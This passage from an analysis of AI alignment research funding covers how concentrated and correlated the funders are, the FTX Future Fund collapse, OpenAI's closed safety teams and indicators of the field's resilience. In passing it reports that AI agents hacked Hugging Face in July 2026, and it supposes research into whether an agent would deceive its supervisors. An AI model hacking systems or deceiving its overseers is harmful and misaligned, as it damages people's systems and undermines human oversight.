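Many of these figures are guesses. Longview's figure for 2026 is double its total for the first half of the year. The OpenAI Foundation's figure includes cybersecurity, biosecurity and the effects of AI on young people, so much less than $250 million may reach alignment. Some money is counted twice because funders give through one another. The table leaves out two small funds for which the bulletin has only one figure.

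Governments pay much less for outside research. The Alignment Project, a fund run by the UK's AI Security Institute, had £27 million for about 60 projects in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026). That is roughly $36 million, the same as a single grant that Coefficient made to Redwood Research, an alignment nonprofit, in November 2025. Part of the fund is private money, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and Microsoft, Anthropic and Schmidt Sciences are also backers. In February the government promised a second round for the summer. But according to the institute's undated web page *The Alignment Project*, applications are closed and a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though the institute expects to offer other academic grants.

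AI companies also employ alignment researchers, but the bulletin doesn't count their salaries. If three companies each spent $200 million a year on alignment staff and computing, that would add about a third to the total for 2026.

### The effective number of funders

A simple count of funders gives a donor of $1 billion the same weight as a donor of $4 million. The effective number of funders takes account of size. If *s*~1~, *s*~2~ and so on are the funders' shares of the money, then

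effective number = 1 ÷ (*s*~1~² + *s*~2~² + …)

If four funders provide 60%, 20%, 10% and 10% of a field's money, the squares of their shares add up to 0.36 + 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.42, and 1/0.42 is about 2.4. The field's funding is therefore about as concentrated as it would be with 2.4 funders of equal size.

The effective number of funders in the table was about 1.8 in 2025 and 2.6 in 2026. Coefficient's share fell from 74% to 56% even though its giving more than doubled. Adding the three invented company payrolls would raise the 2026 figure to 4.3, so an evaluator has to say whether the count includes companies.

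The effective number can rise even when a field loses most of its money. If the funder with 60% leaves, the other three provide 50%, 25% and 25% of what remains, and the effective number rises to 2.7. The evaluator should therefore also report how much money would be left. Without Coefficient, the funders in the table would still give $780 million in 2026, more than all of them gave in 2025.

That is a better position than most fields in this situation have had, but the comparison with 2025 is a little misleading. Coefficient has been encouraging its grantees to budget for more computing power and higher salaries. An organisation that has doubled its staff on this advice can't return to its 2025 budget without laying people off.

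### Funders who could lose their money together

The calculation so far assumes that funders' losses are independent, but much of the wealth of alignment's donors depends on the value of a few AI companies. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, though Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that he and Tuna moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025. Coefficient has AI investments of its own and has promised some of the future equity to a malaria charity, according to the Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026). Austin Chen, founder of the small funder Manifund, suspects in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026) that Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, who finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund, are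 both heavily exposed to AI.

New donors will add to this exposure. Anthropic went public in November 2026, and its seven co-founders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity. That equity was worth $112 billion at the offer price, but the pledge covers all causes. Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, so nobody yet knows how much will go to alignment. Stan (2026) argues in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of AI companies is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations".

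An evaluator can allow for this by counting funders that share the same exposure as a single funder. If Coefficient, the OpenAI Foundation and the Survival and Flourishing Fund are counted this way, the effective number of funders for 2026 falls from 2.6 to 1.8. If Longview's donors also made their money in AI, it falls to 1.2.

Real funders are seldom completely independent or completely tied together. Suppose the correlation between changes in any two funders' giving is *r*, and every funder's giving is equally volatile. With *H* for the sum of the squared shares,

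effective number = 1 ÷ [*H* + *r*(1 − *H*)]

In the example with four funders, *H* is 0.42, so the effective number of funders is about 2.4 if there is no correlation between them. A correlation of 0.5 lowers it to 1/0.71, or about 1.4. At a correlation of 1, the effective number is 1 however many funders there are.

Donors with unrelated fortunes may still leave together if they take the same advice. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post, Coefficient staff expect about $1 billion for AI in 2026 from Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation, plus more from dozens of funders whom Coefficient advises. Tuna told Stanford PACS (2026), a university centre on philanthropy, that Coefficient had directed more than $200 million from other donors in 2025, across all its causes. These donors make Coefficient less dependent on one couple, but they give the field less protection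 if Coefficient stops prioritising it.

Chen asked several people in the field how likely the leading AI companies were to lose about 80% of their value within two years. One person said they would have guessed more than 10%. Another comment was that the loss might not matter much, because safety funding would be worth less in such a world, presumably because AI would be advancing more slowly. Less research may be needed in that case, but researchers who left during the crash would be hard to replace if progress resumed.

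### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

Alignment research has already lost one large funder without warning. The foundation of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX launched its Future Fund in February 2022. Within four months, the fund had made 262 grants worth $132 million, including about $32 million for AI safety, according to Longterm Wiki's *FTX Future Fund*. The Future Fund (2022) reported in June that 237 of these grants, averaging about $240,000, came through an open call or outside experts who distributed money on its behalf. When FTX went bankrupt in November, the fund's whole team resigned, and about $160 million in promised grants across all causes went unpaid.

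Some recipients had little other money to rely on. PYMNTS (2023), citing a Reuters report, describes a doctoral student who had to drop out and other academics who were trying to pay back the money they had received.

Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient was then called, replaced part of the money. It paused most new commitments in the affected areas while it worked out what it could afford, but invited the fund's stranded grantees to apply. It guaranteed no funding and expected to reject some applicants, possibly "a sizeable fraction", because it was raising its standard for all grants. It eventually recommended $753,162 to help individual grantees change careers. It listed its grants to affected organisations separately, so its total support was larger.

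Open Philanthropy had no investments in FTX, but its available assets lost almost half their value in 2022 as the stock market fell, according to *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023*, by its chief executive, Alexander Berger. The field's two largest philanthropic funders therefore became poorer in the same year. But a donor with large reserves can keep giving through a bad year, and Open Philanthropy's giving across all causes rose from about $400 million in 2021 to over $650 million in 2022, and to more than $750 million in 2023, according to its review of that year.

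The field survived the collapse of FTX, and its estimated full-time technical staff doubled between 2022 and 2025. But this is weak evidence of how it would cope without Coefficient (formerly Open Philanthropy). The Future Fund had existed for only nine months, so few people had built careers on its money, and Open Philanthropy, a larger funder, stayed. OpenAI released ChatGPT in the same month that FTX failed, which brought new attention to AI and makes it hard to tell how much faster the field might have grown without the collapse. The collapse probably left alignment more dependent on Open Philanthropy.

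The episode could still provide better evidence. Some grantees had received all their money by November 2022, and others had only been promised theirs. An evaluator could compare how many in each group were still working on alignment three years later, much as Tham and colleagues did for laboratories whose grants came late. Open Philanthropy's rescue of some grantees would reduce the difference between the groups, so the evaluator would need to know which ones it helped.

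### When a company closes its alignment team

Company teams can end just as suddenly. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" team and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. In May 2024 the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining staff to other groups. Leike said that safety had come second to products, and soon went to lead similar work at Anthropic. That October OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team, whose head, Miles Brundage, left to work on AI policy independently.

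Jan Leike could continue his alignment research after leaving OpenAI because Anthropic, a rival, was hiring. If several companies cut their alignment staff in the same year, the researchers would have to look to universities and nonprofits, which might pay their salaries but would struggle to match a company's computing power. A team's closure also doesn't prove that its work has stopped, since staff may continue it on another team. An evaluator could list the members of a closed team and record two years later who employs them, whether they still work on alignment, and whether they still publish.

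### Whether companies would pay instead

Companies might keep the field alive because they need it. Customers will be reluctant to give an AI system important work if they can't rely on it to do what they intend. The UK government used this argument to attract partners to the Alignment Project. It called trust one of the largest barriers to AI adoption and invited venture funding for alignment start-ups. Companies already use reinforcement learning from human feedback in their products.

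Some companies also want research they don't control. OpenAI announced a $7.5 million grant to the Alignment Project in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, arguing that no single organisation can make advanced AI safe and that outside researchers can pursue ideas of their own. After a group of AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, in July 2026, OpenAI brought in Redwood Research to help analyse the attack.

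The main objection is that companies have reason to fund alignment research only if it improves a product or produces results they are willing to publish. They will fund a method that makes an AI agent follow instructions more reliably, but they might not fund a study of whether that agent would deceive its supervisors, particularly if the study found that it would.

Companies can also restrict how researchers use their funding. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers grants of up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, the company's own service, to support safety research on models that anyone can download. These credits help researchers who already have a salary, but they can't pay for a new post.

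The Hugging Face investigation supports both sides. OpenAI wanted outside analysis, but it relied on Redwood already existing, and Coefficient had helped to start Redwood. Berger told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that this kind of infrastructure "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". Berger runs Coefficient, so he has an interest in saying this, but the size of the grants supports his claim. He also said that government AI safety institutes had found it hard to keep their staff. Irving, formerly chief scientist of the British institute, now runs Resolution with Coefficient's funding.

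Company demand could therefore keep many alignment researchers employed while the field's questions become narrower. To test this, an evaluator could sort recent work by topic and find the topics on which only grant-funded groups publish, since those are the most likely to disappear with the grants. Company money would also offer little protection if AI valuations crashed, because companies would cut payrolls just as donors became poorer.

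### Ranking the indicators for alignment

The most useful indicators show who would pay for researchers if Coefficient stopped funding the field, and whether new researchers would still enter it. The table lists the most informative indicators first.

| Indicator | Data needed | Result that suggests survival | Result that suggests dependence | When it would show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Posts and entrants paid by others | Staff lists, contract lengths and the original source of each salary | Others pay for enough recruits to replace leavers | Hiring stops when the main funder's grants do | Hiring within months, posts in one to three years |
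| 2. Ties renewed without the main funder's grants | Joint papers, reports and posts, with the funding of each author | Pairs renew ties about as often as similar pairs in machine learning | Most renewed ties rely on the main funder's money | A forecast before any cut, a result two to four years after |
| 3. New authors after a cut | A fixed topic search, with each newcomer's employer and funder | Newcomers arrive at the same rate as in comparison topics | Newcomers fall behind those topics | One to three years |
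| 4. Paper counts | The same search every year, including forum posts and company reports | Output on the field's own questions keeps pace with AI research | Output on those questions falls | Two to four years |
| 5. Self-description | Dated CVs and web pages for a fixed list of people | People keep both the name and the topic | People drop both | One to five years |
| 6. Journal titles | Submissions, new authors and the source of each journal's money | Submissions hold up and someone new pays | The journal closes or fills its pages with other subjects | Several years, if at all |

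**Posts and entrants** come first because salaries are what most researchers would lose. Before any cut, an evaluator can ask each organisation how many posts it could still pay for after one and two years without new money from Coefficient. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support (2026)* names Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among one research nonprofit's backers, but an evaluator would need to know each funder's share to work out how many staff the nonprofit could keep. The evaluator also has to trace money through intermediaries, because a small fund may be spending a grant from Coefficient.

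Suppose 15% of the field's 600 full-time technical researchers leave each year, and funders other than Coefficient pay for 45 recruits a year. Without Coefficient's funding, the field would shrink towards 300 researchers, the size at which 45 would leave each year, if the other funders could also pay for 300 posts. The number of applicants is a poor guide to how many researchers would remain, since there are far more applicants than paid places, such as those on the MATS fellowship.

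Existing grants would delay the damage. Coefficient's latest funding for Redwood is more than $70 million over two years, and its funding for Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, is $68 million over three. If Coefficient stopped making grants at the end of 2026, both organizations could probably keep most of their staff into 2028. They would have reason to stop hiring much sooner, so an evaluator should look at job vacancies before headcounts.

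**Renewed ties** rank second because an analyst can study them while the funder is still active, by removing the work it paid for and checking whether the remaining work still connects the community. Acknowledgements are a poor way to identify funded work in alignment, because forum posts often have none and employees of grant-funded organisations may not mention the grant. The analyst should also classify authors by who funds their employer.

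New authors who join the field after a funding cut would be the most direct evidence of recruitment, but nobody can collect that evidence before the cut happens. Doctoral students who already have a stipend will keep publishing for a few years, so the evaluator should count them separately. An encouraging first year would prove little. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a study of 323 events from 2005 to June 2026, finds that money and research attention seldom change at the same time and that one tends to follow the other by years.

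Paper counts could miss a severe loss. Only 16% of the 2026 conference papers on safety had a detected link to a dedicated organisation or funder. If all of those papers disappeared, another year of growth like the last, when the count rose by a third, would more than offset the loss. Counting papers by topic would help, especially on subjects such as control that rarely appear at conferences.

**Self-description**, or whether people say they work on alignment, can change even when the research doesn't. A company may call ordinary product testing "alignment" to reassure customers, and a researcher may drop the word to win a grant in computer security. Self-description is useful mainly for finding people whom a search for the field's name would miss.

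**Journal titles** come last because they can easily outlast the research. The AAAI track, for example, could continue for years by publishing ordinary machine learning papers. For the Alignment Journal, an evaluator should find out who pays after the philanthropic money for its first year runs out, and how many of its authors have salaries that don't depend on the same donors.
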